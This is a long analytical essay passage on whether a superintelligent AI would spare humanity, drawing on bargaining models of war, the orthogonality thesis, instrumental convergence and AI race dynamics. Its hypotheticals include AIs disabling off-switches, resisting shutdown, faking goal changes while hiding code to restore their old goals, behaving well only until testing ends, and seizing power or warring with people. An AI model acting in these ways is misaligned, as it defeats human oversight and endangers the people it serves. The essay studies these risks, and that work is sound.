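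Barnett says most people he asks expect genetically engineered humans to trade with ordinary ones, even if the engineered humans became much smarter. They expect the same of human minds running on computers. People who worry about AI tell him these cases are different because such beings would share human values. He replies that in standard economic models, parties avoid war because of what they would lose by fighting, whether or not they share values.

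Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, also doubts that any single AI will be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects misaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labor for property. His scenario is milder than Thompson's because someone can still enforce laws on the AIs.

Even when an agent is certain to win a war, the bargaining range leaves people something, but no more than the agent would lose by fighting. That might be enough if the agent already had the rest of the Sun's light, because it would give up so little by leaving Earth its share that it could lose more in even a small war. An agent still confined to Earth would be giving up far more. And if the agent could block Earth's sunlight, there might be no war in which people could inflict losses on it.

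Leonard Dung, whose paper Barnett was commenting on, replied that a single coordinated agent with enough power and no concern for people would probably try to take control. Dung finds it harder to say what would happen if the AIs were less united or cared about people a little. Barnett thinks they may well be divided. He notes that some group of people owns more than 99% of the world's wealth and could take over if it acted as one, but its members aren't coordinated, so it doesn't. This comparison is less reassuring if AIs can merge as easily as some optimists think.

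Wei Dai pointed out in the same thread that economists don't agree on why people go to war either. *Will AI and humanity go to war* applies the bargaining model to AIs of roughly human ability and argues that information failures and commitment problems are especially likely between these AIs and people.

### Promises to people

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares think any bargain with a superintelligence would fail because it wouldn't keep its promises. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that people could still shut down. It offers them a large share of the universe if they let it grow into a superintelligence.

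They expect the AI to break the deal. They think people sometimes keep promises even when doing so no longer benefits them because evolution gave them a general dislike of cheating, and that AI training is unlikely to produce the same instinct. Nobody could punish the AI once it was superintelligent. They compare this to European colonists who broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

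Even an AI that had truly bound itself to keep a deal would struggle to prove it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car for $8,000. If a working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one is worth nothing, buying makes sense only if the chance that the car works is above 80%. But if the dealer can tell that you know nothing about cars, they will bring out a broken one. An AI could offer people tools for reading its mind, but people would have no way of knowing whether the tools worked. Two superintelligences might be able to check each other well enough to make a deal that left people out.

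Thompson's model is a partial answer, because most of it doesn't depend on the agent keeping its word. The monopolist leaves people enough to live on because taking everything would reduce its future income, and the agent with only one chance pays first. Barnett answers that in a world full of very smart AIs, many would have a stake in stopping any one of them from taking over.

These answers work only while people are useful or someone can punish the agent. A bargain may hold for years and then fail when the balance of power shifts, and a patient agent might plan for that from the start.

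### Survival without control

Thompson's model is mainly about whether people would lose everything. But permanent loss of human control is also a catastrophe, and the model's monopolist would rule people forever. Thompson accepts that it might enslave them but argues that it would leave them enough to stay productive.

People would keep less if high taxes did little to reduce how much they produced. Suppose they produce 100 when the agent takes 30% and 45 when it takes 60%. The agent gets 30 at the lower rate and 27 at the higher one, so it chooses the lower rate and leaves them 70. If they would still produce 80 at the higher rate, the agent would get 48, so it would choose that rate and leave them 32.

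Barnett distinguishes between two kinds of future that people might call disempowerment. In one, people get less than 1% of the world's income but have a high standard of living, and AIs generally treat them well. In the other, people live in permanent poverty and oppression. He considers the first acceptable and thinks it is more or less the default. A high standard of living on such a small share is arithmetically possible, since 1% of an economy a thousand times the size of today's would be ten times what the world now produces. But if AIs held all the power, people would keep that income only as long as the AIs let them.

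## Whether intelligence brings sensible goals, and what narrow objectives do

Thompson's model starts with a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. Some optimists reject that starting point. They think a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to have reasonable goals, so nobody would need to bribe or threaten it into leaving people alone.

### Understanding people and caring about them

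One version of this view is that a superintelligence would be too clever to misread its instructions. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, describes some of the disasters that pessimists imagine: an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town, and one told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He thinks these stories are self-refuting because they assume that people could build an all-powerful AI but be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the AI could rewire brains but cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". Pinker argues that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and balancing conflicting goals.

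A superintelligence would probably understand what people meant, but it could still cause a flood, just as a tax lawyer can use a loophole while knowing what the legislature intended. Suppose the AI scores outcomes only by how far the water is from the target level. It may know that a flood would horrify the engineers, and it could explain why. That knowledge helps it predict what the engineers will do, but it doesn't change how the AI scores outcomes.

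Pinker's own account of intelligence supports this reply. He writes in the same essay that "goals are extraneous to the intelligence", and argues from this that an AI needn't want to dominate anyone, since people got that urge from natural selection. But it also follows that an AI needn't want to do what people meant.

Pinker's argument does work for an AI whose goal is already to do what people mean, because more intelligence would make it more helpful. The hard part is giving it that goal and checking that it has it. Pinker trusts testing and a culture of safety, which he credits with cutting deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents by more than 95% from their peaks. But unlike a faulty boiler, an AI that understood its testers could behave as they wished until they had finished.

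Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse A.I*, doubts that a computer could want anything without emotions. He quotes the science writer Michael Chorost, who thinks that an AI with wants would have to live with rewards and punishments, including punishments from people. *When It Comes to AI, Think Protopia, Not Dystopia or Utopia*, published in Shermer's magazine Skeptic, extends Chorost's idea by arguing that an AI would develop a moral sense because it would have to bargain in a human-dominated economy. It also argues that by the time the AI could imagine covering the Earth with solar panels, it would know that doing so was wrong.

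Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, answers an earlier article by Shermer with the mathematician Olle Häggström's example of a heat-seeking missile, which doesn't need emotions to hit its target. In the relevant sense, an agent "wants" something if it chooses actions that tend to bring it about. Torres also points out that builders kill ants on a construction site without hating them.

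Chorost's bargaining AI might develop a lasting habit of fairness, as many children do. It might instead learn only that fairness benefits it while people are strong, in which case it would have no reason to be fair once they were weak.

### The orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else.

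A chess program searches through possible moves and ranks them by the chance of winning. If you reverse the ranking, the same search will find the quickest way to lose. Bostrom thinks a far more general intelligence could likewise pursue goals as odd as counting grains of sand or making paperclips. He allows a few exceptions, such as a superintelligence whose final goal is to be stupid.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pessimists defend the modest claim that clever agents with terrible goals are possible, then rely on the stronger claim that we are likely to build them. This criticism is fair. The possibility of such agents refutes the claim that a superintelligence would always want sensible things, but it doesn't make them likely. Developers don't pick goals at random, so the risk depends on what their training methods produce.

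### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

The instrumental convergence thesis is a reason to doubt that a superintelligence with an odd goal would pursue it harmlessly. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who did most to develop the thesis, argue that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, including survival, self-improvement and acquiring resources. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) compares this to guessing that a stranger values health and wealth, which would probably help them get whatever they want from life.

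Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it can disable the switch without hindering the delivery, doing so raises its chance of success from 95% to 100%. It would have the same reason to disable the switch if it were delivering a vaccine or a bomb.

An agent would also normally protect its final goal. For example, an AI that wants paperclips would judge a switch to wanting thumbtacks by the number of paperclips that would result, because it has no other standard. If it would make 1,000 paperclips by keeping its goal and 10 by switching, it would keep its goal.

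Goals that look compatible can still clash over resources. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy in a world of red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they are rivals. Grace accepts that many goals would give a true utility maximiser a reason to control everything it could, with exceptions such as goals that are easy to satisfy or that concern only the near future.

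But she doubts that AIs have to be utility maximisers. Finding the best possible action takes too much computation for any physical machine, so real systems can only approximate it, and some may not come close. She describes a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It would work reliably in familiar conditions without looking for strange new ways to tidy, and it would have no reason to turn itself into a more consistent agent. Customers might prefer such a machine, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

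Commercial pressure also works in the other direction. A machine that follows rules needs a person to do the high-level planning, and many buyers want AI so that they don't have to pay that person. Grace grants this but argues that buyers will stop short of full maximisers if maximisers keep doing things nobody wanted. Her argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer.

### Whether a superintelligence would see what is worth pursuing

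A more ambitious argument for optimism relies on moral realism, the view that some things are right or worth pursuing regardless of what anyone wants. If this view is correct, a superintelligence might discover moral truths the way it discovers mathematical ones, and then act on them.

Realists find an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit useful. A man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that he will mind when the day comes. If Tuesday's pain is 100 and Wednesday's is 1, he counts them today as 0 and 1, so by his own preferences he chooses correctly.

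Most people would call that crazy. If they are right, goals can be irrational as well as means, and filling the planet with paperclips might be crazy in the same way. Realists add that people have already reasoned their way past some of their evolved instincts, and that it would be strange if a far better reasoner could master physics and calculus but never notice that suffering is bad.

Yet Parfit's man isn't missing any facts and hasn't made a mistake in logic, so it isn't obvious that making him cleverer would help. Reasoning could correct him if his beliefs or preferences were inconsistent, but they aren't. Someone can think his indifference is unreasonable and still accept the orthogonality thesis, because he could have that indifference and be a genius.

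*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) lists three conditions that would all have to hold for morality to restrain a superintelligence: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and any such agent that knows it is compelled to act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. If the first had a 60% chance of being true, and each of the others had a 60% chance given that the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three would be about 22%. Häggström is sceptical, but he agrees that the possibility lowers the risk somewhat.

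The true morality would also have to favor keeping people alive. Bostrom considers what would happen if pleasure were the only thing of value. A superintelligence that acted on this would turn matter into whatever produced the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be very inefficient by that measure. He suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and nearly all the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure. A committed moral realist could reply that if killing everyone were right, we shouldn't object. That may be consistent, but it gives no reason to expect that people would survive.

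### Whether the standard argument uses two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a related objection that doesn't begin by assuming moral realism. They reduce the usual argument for danger to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think each premise is true on its own, but only because the two use "intelligence" in different senses.

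In the premise about control, "intelligence" means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities at a higher level. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon argue that neither meaning supports both claims. People can reflect on their goals and change them, so an agent with more general intelligence should be able to as well. An agent with only instrumental intelligence might be like today's superhuman chess programs, which have no information about the world beyond the board and pose no threat to people.

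A game-playing AI would have to think beyond the game to become dangerous. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that realises it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system capable of those thoughts would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They say pessimists seem to draw an arbitrary line between these two kinds of thought.

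Häggström replies that the line isn't arbitrary. The program can think about anything a person can, including whether killing everyone would be bad. But a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. To this program, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", so if killing everyone wouldn't affect the number of wins, the claim that it would be bad is false by the program's standard. The thoughts about bribery and power supplies pass the same test because those things do affect how often it wins.

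A superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, and probably would sometimes, but it would judge the goal by that same goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't broaden its narrow outlook and see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that an AI that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier".

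He admits that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that agents can have stable final goals of this kind. The reply is a good answer to the charge that the argument for danger confuses two meanings of a word, because an agent can think as broadly as it likes about means without having any reason to change its ends. It is weaker as a prediction about real AIs, which learn their goals in training and may not have one clear goal to use as a standard. Häggström thinks people are much the same, and that we try out different goals because we don't know what our final goals are, if we have any.

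An AI in that condition might well change its mind, but not necessarily in a direction people would like. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that an AI's goals might drift over time and settle at one of several resting points. The orthogonality thesis implies that almost any goal could be a resting point, while the strongest form of moral realism implies that there is only one. If the truth is somewhere in between, developers would need to start an AI's goals close enough to a good resting point for them to settle there.

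Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they say they could be wrong about the larger argument.

### Agents that change their goals to get a better deal

An agent that wants only paperclips may have one good reason to change its goal, which is that others would then treat it better. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI whose programmers fear it. The programmers wouldn't believe a promise to look after them, so the AI rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want.

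Suppose the AI would make a million paperclips if it survived, but the programmers will switch it off with 90% probability if it keeps its old goal. Keeping the goal then yields 100,000 paperclips on average. If changing the goal guarantees its survival and it would still make 400,000, it should change. It still judges the choice by the number of paperclips, so this is an exception to the rule that agents protect their goals, but not to the reasoning behind that rule.

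Miller and colleagues think such changes will usually happen only when the agent cares how others will treat it and those others can at least partly see its goal. They distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, that any intelligence can be combined with any goal in every environment, from a weak one, that this is possible in at least one environment. Their examples count against the strong thesis. An agent among rivals may have to give up part of its original goal, or nearly all of it in extreme competition. An agent far more powerful than everyone else can keep its goal, so the weak thesis still applies to it.

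This helps people only if they have power over an AI while it is still deciding what to become. They must also be able to check the change, because faking it would better serve the AI's original goal. Miller and colleagues mention that the AI might hide a virus near its own code to restore that goal later.

A series of sensible changes to an agent's goal can also end in disaster for the agent itself. In one example, a paperclip maximiser allies with a thumbtack maximiser, and each changes its goal to value both things equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Allying with it would produce so many extra thumbtacks that both agree. Each change was an improvement by the goal the agent had at the time, but the former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented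 this by making itself unable to accept any change that was bad for paperclips, but then the thumbtack maximiser would have had less reason to trust it.

### What a narrow objective does

An objective doesn't have to be as odd as paperclips to do harm. It may be something people do want, with other things they want left out. Suppose there are 100 units of land to divide between factories, a, and parks, b, and the true value of the result to people is

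√a + √b.

Because of the square roots, the first few units of either are worth more than later ones, so the best division is 50 and 50, worth about 14.1. An agent that counts only factories chooses 100 and 0, which is worth 10. It has made no error, since no other division contains more factories.

A less competent agent would have been better for people. If it had tried to build factories everywhere but overlooked 10 units, it would have left people with √90 + √10, or about 12.6.

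The loss grows as the agent's objective leaves out more of what people care about. If people care equally about 25 uses of the land, the best plan gives each use 4 units and is worth 25 × √4 = 50. An agent that counts only one use gives it all 100 units, which is worth √100 = 10, a fifth as much. The loss can also be larger when some things are worth little without others. If b is farmland and people have no other source of food, a better formula for the true value might be √(a × b). An even split is then worth 50, and the agent's choice, which leaves no farmland, is worth nothing.

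Testing may not reveal the problem. In the factories and parks example, if the land starts with 20 units of factories and 80 of parks, its value is about 13.4. A weak agent that can convert only 30 units of parks into factories produces an even split and raises the value to 14.1, so the tests look like a success. A stronger agent with the same objective converts all the parks and lowers the value to 10.

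People disagree about how closely an AI's goals would have to match human ones. Torres compares getting them 90% right to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted. Grace thinks this kind of worry rests on examples that leave out a value entirely. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from many pictures of faces almost never do. She expects an AI that learns human values from examples to make small, harmless errors rather than miss a value entirely.

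The arithmetic partly supports her. An agent that values parks half as much as people do, and so maximises √a + ½√b, chooses 80 and 20. That is worth about 13.4 to people, or 95% of the best result. But this depends on the agent valuing each extra factory less than the last. An agent that maximises a + 0.9b, with parks weighted almost correctly, builds factories on everything, because a unit of factories is always worth slightly more to it than a unit of parks. Grace also makes an exception for an AI that only pretends to have learned the right values, because its real values could be almost anything.

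## How hidden information and unreliable promises lead rational agents to fight

Even an agent with a narrow objective has a reason to avoid war, because fighting uses up resources it could have put toward that objective. But Fearon's two causes of war, hidden information and unenforceable promises, can keep it from reaching a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting.

### Guessing what the other side will accept

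In the earlier dispute over a territory worth 100, A would win a war with probability 0.6 and lose 10 by fighting, so war is worth 50 to A. Suppose A doesn't know how much B would lose by fighting. A strong B has bunkers and full warehouses and would lose only 5, so war is worth 40 − 5 = 35 to it. A weak B would lose 35, so war is worth only 5 to it.

A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A demands 65, B keeps 35, which is just enough for even a strong B to accept. If A demands 95, a weak B accepts the remaining 5 but a strong B fights. A demand in between is never A's best choice, because a strong B would still fight and a weak B would have accepted 95.

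Let q be the probability that B is weak. Demanding 95 is then worth

95q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 45q

to A, which is more than 65 whenever q is above one third. If weak and strong are equally likely, the tough demand is worth 72.5 on average, so a rational A makes it and ends up at war with every strong B. In those wars A gets 50 and B gets 35, although a split of 60 and 40 would have been better for both.

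Both sides in these wars agree that A has a 60% chance of winning, so the LessWrong commenter's explanation, that the sides disagree about who would win, doesn't apply. A's estimate of q may also be the best anyone could make from A's evidence.

A is more careful if it has more to lose. If A lost 40 from fighting instead of 10, it would make the tough demand only if B had more than a 60% chance of being weak. Fearon proves a more general result for cases where B's losses from war can take any value in a range. Under fairly mild assumptions, A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own losses are small enough.

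A strong B can't solve the problem by saying it is strong. If A lowered its demand to 65 for any B that claimed to be strong, a weak B would make the same claim and gain 30, so A ignores it. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to say this whether or not it would fight.

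B could show that it is strong by doing something a weak B wouldn't find worthwhile, such as mobilising its army. A can be sure only if a weak B would lose more by sending this signal than the 30 it could gain by bluffing. Fearon notes that such signals often work by creating a real risk of war. A small country may even fight a war it expects to lose, to show others that it is hard to conquer.

### When proof helps

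Software agents might be able to prove their strength, which states can only claim. Suppose B can let A check its strength, and the two then share equally whatever they save by not fighting. If B is strong, they save 15, so B gets 42.5 instead of the 35 it would get from war. A strong B therefore has a good reason to let A check, and A can infer from a refusal that B is weak.

This also works when there are many levels of strength. The strongest agents prove their strength first. Others can then infer that anyone who stays silent is weaker, so the next strongest have a reason to prove their strength too, and so on down to the weakest. Economists call this unravelling.

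*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton 2023), the published version of their 2022 paper, lists cases in which unravelling fails. Proof may take a lot of resources, or B may have no way to prove its strength even if A suspects it. Proof may also expose a weak point, as in the paper's example of the two countries. If A could use what it learned from the proof to do 10 worth of damage, a strong B would end up with 32.5, so it would rather fight.

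Japan had a similar difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Its chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. Japan couldn't correct them, because they had no reason to believe its claims about its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Proof can also be useless to the side that gives it. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies situations in which one party can prove something about itself before the other makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A shopper who proves that she would pay up to $50 for a lamp gains nothing, because the seller will charge her $50. Similarly, if A demands 65 from any B that proves its strength, a strong B gets 35, no more than it would get from war. The paper shows that such situations can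 have equilibria ranging from full disclosure to none. A could encourage disclosure by promising to demand only 60, but B would have to trust A not to raise the demand after seeing the proof.

Hidden information is probably only part of the explanation for war. If it often caused leaders to disagree about who would win, we would expect rational leaders in a crisis to conclude that an opponent who stood firm was stronger than they had thought. Fearon says he doesn't know of a single clear case of this. He suggests that the limits of human reasoning may be a more important cause of such disagreements, which would be good news if superintelligences reasoned better.

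In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) adds that hidden information does not explain long wars well, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Learning more can also make war more likely. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it learned his aims.

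### Promises that won't be worth keeping

Now suppose A and B have no secrets, but B is growing stronger. They have 100 to divide today and will have another 400 in the future. A would win a war today with probability 0.6, but a future war with probability only 0.2. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner of a war today gets both the 100 and the future 400.

Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290 to A and 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190 to B. If they don't fight now, B can later threaten a war that would be worth 0.8 × 400 − 10 = 310 to B, so B will leave A at most 90 of the 400. Even if B gives A all of today's prize, peace is worth at most 100 + 90 = 190 to A, which is less than the 290 A expects from fighting now, so A attacks.

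A binding deal that gave A between 290 and 310 of the total would suit both sides. To give A 290, B would have to hand over all of today's 100 and promise 190 of the future 400. But when the time came, B would get at least 310 by breaking its promise and only 210 by keeping it. A knows this, so it has no reason to believe the promise.

Fearon points out that A attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once B was stronger, not because it fears a later attack. Each side understands the other's motives perfectly, so making them more intelligent wouldn't help unless it also helped B make a binding promise.

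To see what makes such a war likely, let V be today's prize, F the future prize, p and p′ A's chances of winning now and later, and c the cost of war to each side. As long as B would have a credible threat of war later, no peace can satisfy A when

(p − p′)F > (1 − p)V + 2c.

The left side is how much A's expected share of the future falls if it waits. The right side is the most B can do to make up for this, which is the part of today's prize that A couldn't expect to win by fighting, plus the costs of war. In the example, the left side is 160 and the right side is 60. Powell finds the same general pattern in models of coups, civil wars and preventive wars, where bargaining can break down if power shifts by more than the surplus available to bargain over.

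Slower change makes peace easier. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.45, it would lose 60 by waiting, and B could just make up for that. A more destructive war would also help, but the cost to each side would have to rise from 10 to 60.

Patience gives a declining power a reason to attack here, whereas in Thompson's model it gave a superintelligence a reason to tax people instead of robbing them. If both sides were so impatient that they valued the future 400 at only 100 today, the left side would be 40 and A could accept peace.

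A rising power may be able to prevent the war by giving up some of its future strength. European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid preventive attacks.

### Surprise attacks and indivisible prizes

Promises can also fail when nobody's power is changing, if striking first gives a big enough advantage. Suppose A would win an open war for the territory worth 100 with probability 0.6, but a surprise attack adds 15 percentage points to the attacker's chances. If war costs each side 10, a surprise attack is worth 75 − 10 = 65 to A and 55 − 10 = 45 to B. No split of the territory can give both sides that much, so at least one always has a reason to attack.

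Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often caused a war by itself. The European powers saw large advantages in striking first in 1914, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages matter more because they leave fewer workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

A prize that can't be divided raises a similar problem. Suppose A and B draw lots for the territory, with a 60% chance for A and 40% for B. The draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, while a war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both prefer the draw beforehand. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing by conceding and can still expect 50 from a war. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves legal fees only if the loser can't go to court afterward.

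### War between AIs and people

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI in *Will AI and humanity go to war*. He considers AIs that are roughly as powerful as people and have goals that conflict with human goals. He leaves out far stronger AIs, because they would lose so little by fighting a helpless opponent that there would be hardly anything to bargain over.

Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree about who would win a war between them. No such war has ever been fought, and nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of military victory. Biological weapons might not harm an AI. Developers train AIs instead of programming their reasoning step by step, so they often can't predict what strategy a system will use. This makes it harder for people to verify an AI's claims about its strength.

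Goldstein acknowledges that uncertainty about a war's outcome is different from disagreement about the odds. If both sides thought they had an even chance of winning, they could still make a deal. But he thinks people might be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AIs as obedient tools.

Suppose people and an AI are competing for a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. People are certain they would win, so they expect to gain 90 from a fight and demand that much to avoid one. The AI correctly believes that each side has an even chance, so it expects to gain 40 and refuses the remaining 10. They fight, even though the AI has made no mistake. The AI would have a good reason to correct people's estimate first, but demonstrating its power might persuade them to shut it down.

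Skill at bargaining may not help either. DiGiovanni and Clifton cite a 2017 experiment in which Lewis and colleagues used trial and error to train an AI to negotiate. This AI failed to reach agreement with people more often than one that imitated human negotiators. The first AI was primitive by today's standards, but its failures fit the theory, since a negotiator who makes tougher demands will lose some deals.

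Goldstein's argument about shifting power is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to be mistaken. He expects AIs to grow more capable as developers use more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps. Growth may be faster once AIs help to improve AIs. If people are in A's position in the earlier example, they have a reason to attack before their chances fall from 60% to 20%, whatever the AI promises. An AI that expected this might attack first.

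He thinks disputes over whether an AI may improve itself, or must have an off-switch, would be especially hard to settle because any concession would shift power. This may be too pessimistic. Fearon found that such concessions lead to war only if even the smallest possible one greatly changes one side's chances of winning. People and an AI might agree on a long series of small upgrades, each in exchange for something. That wouldn't work if a small upgrade could unexpectedly produce a large jump in ability.

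Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AIs improve and how much they can do to improve other AIs. As long as people control the computers and the electricity, they can slow the AIs' growth without fighting a war, which declining states usually can't do to their rivals.

Shifting power could also cause a war between human states. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that Fearon's two mechanisms, especially unreliable promises, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Such a war could be catastrophic even though no AI had chosen it.

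Goldstein's other concern is that a war with AIs would be hard to limit. He illustrates it with these payoffs, with people's first in each pair:

| | AIs limit the war | AIs wage total war |
|---|---|---|
| People limit the war | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.3 |
| People wage total war | 0.3, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Each side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. In human wars, enemies have often relied on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, which are obvious places to stop that each side expects the other to notice, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Many of these have no equivalent for AIs, which may have no civilians or territory and may run in data centres inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating new focal points, for instance by giving AIs their own territory or publishing a list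 that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

This is the weakest part of his case, because people and AIs could discuss limits openly. Fearon thinks two states could easily solve this kind of problem by talking. But a side that planned total war would still want its enemy to hold back, since it would then get 0.3 instead of 0.1. It would therefore promise restraint too, so talking might not solve the problem.

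### Whether better technology would arrive in time

In principle, conditional commitments and disclosures like those in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model could prevent these wars. Clifton gives three reasons AIs might not be able to make them when they need to.

A race with rivals may leave no time to build a more transparent successor. An optimist can answer that both rivals would gain if they stopped together. They could also make themselves transparent in stages, with each taking a step only after the other had. Checking that a rival has paused should be easier than inspecting its reasoning, because training a large AI takes many chips and a lot of electricity. But if one secret training run could decide the contest, each side would need to be sure of detecting it.

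Another problem is that AIs may be able to start a destructive war before they can build transparent successors, since disabling a power grid may be much easier than proving what a neural network will do. Optimists reply that an AI good enough at engineering to be so dangerous might soon learn to build such a successor. Until then, it could use the methods people already use when they don't trust each other, such as neutral inspectors, deposits held by a third party and payment in instalments. These methods often work, and most human conflicts don't end in war, but a single war in the meantime could be a catastrophe.

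The last is that some facts, such as how willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight, may take too much computation to prove. Clifton adds that it may be hard to verify what another civilisation discloses.

A deal doesn't require perfect knowledge. In the first example, suppose A can estimate what war is worth to a strong B to within 7. The true figure is 35, so the estimate is between 28 and 42. If A offers 7 more than its estimate, B gets at least 35 and accepts, and A keeps at least 51, more than the 50 it would get from war. A more destructive war leaves room for larger errors, because the two sides save more by avoiding the war. This approach doesn't work if B can distort the estimate by more than A has allowed for, which a superintelligence bargaining with people might be able to do.

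## How competition rewards haste over caution

Rivals can cause a disaster without attacking each other. If the first to finish a dangerous project gets most of the benefit, each rival has a reason to skip precautions, even when all fear an accident.

### How bad the disaster has to be

Suppose two parties are racing for a prize worth 100, and each chooses to be careful or hasty. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50. If only one is hasty, there is a 20% chance of disaster, and otherwise the hasty party wins 90% of the time. If both are hasty, the chance of disaster is 40%, and otherwise each wins half the time. A disaster destroys the prize, and each party loses a further L, whoever caused it.

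Against a careful rival, haste is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.2L = 72 − 0.2L, and care is worth 50. Against a hasty rival, haste is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.4L = 30 − 0.4L, and care is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 − 0.2L = 8 − 0.2L. In both cases, haste adds 22 to the expected gain and 0.2L to the expected loss, so it is the better choice only when L is below 110.

These are one party's payoffs on either side of the threshold:

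| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| L = 100, careful | 50 | −12 |
| L = 100, hasty | 52 | −10 |
| L = 150, careful | 50 | −22 |
| L = 150, hasty | 42 | −30 |

When L is 100, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both parties are hasty and each expects to lose 10, although each could have had 50 at no risk if both had been careful. When L is 150, both are careful even without a treaty.

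Optimists and sceptics tend to disagree about whether L is above the threshold. Optimists argue that L must be enormous because a real catastrophe would destroy the racers too. That is a good argument if the racers know the risk and highly value their own survival. But L includes only the racers' own losses. If a disaster would cause losses of 100 to each racer and a million to the rest of the world, two selfish racers would still be hasty.

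They may also underestimate the risk. If both believe that the chance of disaster is 5% with one hasty party and 10% with two, the threshold rises from 110 to 710. One party's underestimate can be enough to endanger everyone. If L is 300, a party that believes the lower figures will be hasty even if its rival believes the higher ones and is careful. Superintelligent agents should underestimate risks less often.

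Better forecasting won't help if an agent's narrow objective makes losing to a rival as bad as dying in a disaster. A paperclip maximiser that expects to make no paperclips if its rival wins has nothing further to lose in a disaster, so its L is zero. It will be hasty unless someone offers it a share of the prize.

### What happens when rivals know more

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners.

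A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the teams' enmity. When e is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the race for 100, enmity is 100 / (100 + L), so the threshold of L = 110 is the same as an enmity of about 0.48.

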